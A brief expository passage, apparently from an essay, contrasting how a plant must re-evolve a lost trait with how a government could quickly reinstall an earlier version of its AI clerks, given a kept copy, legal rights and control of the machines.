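Instant copying would make repair faster too. A plant that has lost its nectar has to evolve it again, if it can. A government could reinstall an earlier version of its AI clerks within hours, provided it had kept a copy, had the legal right to use it and controlled the machines the clerks ran on.
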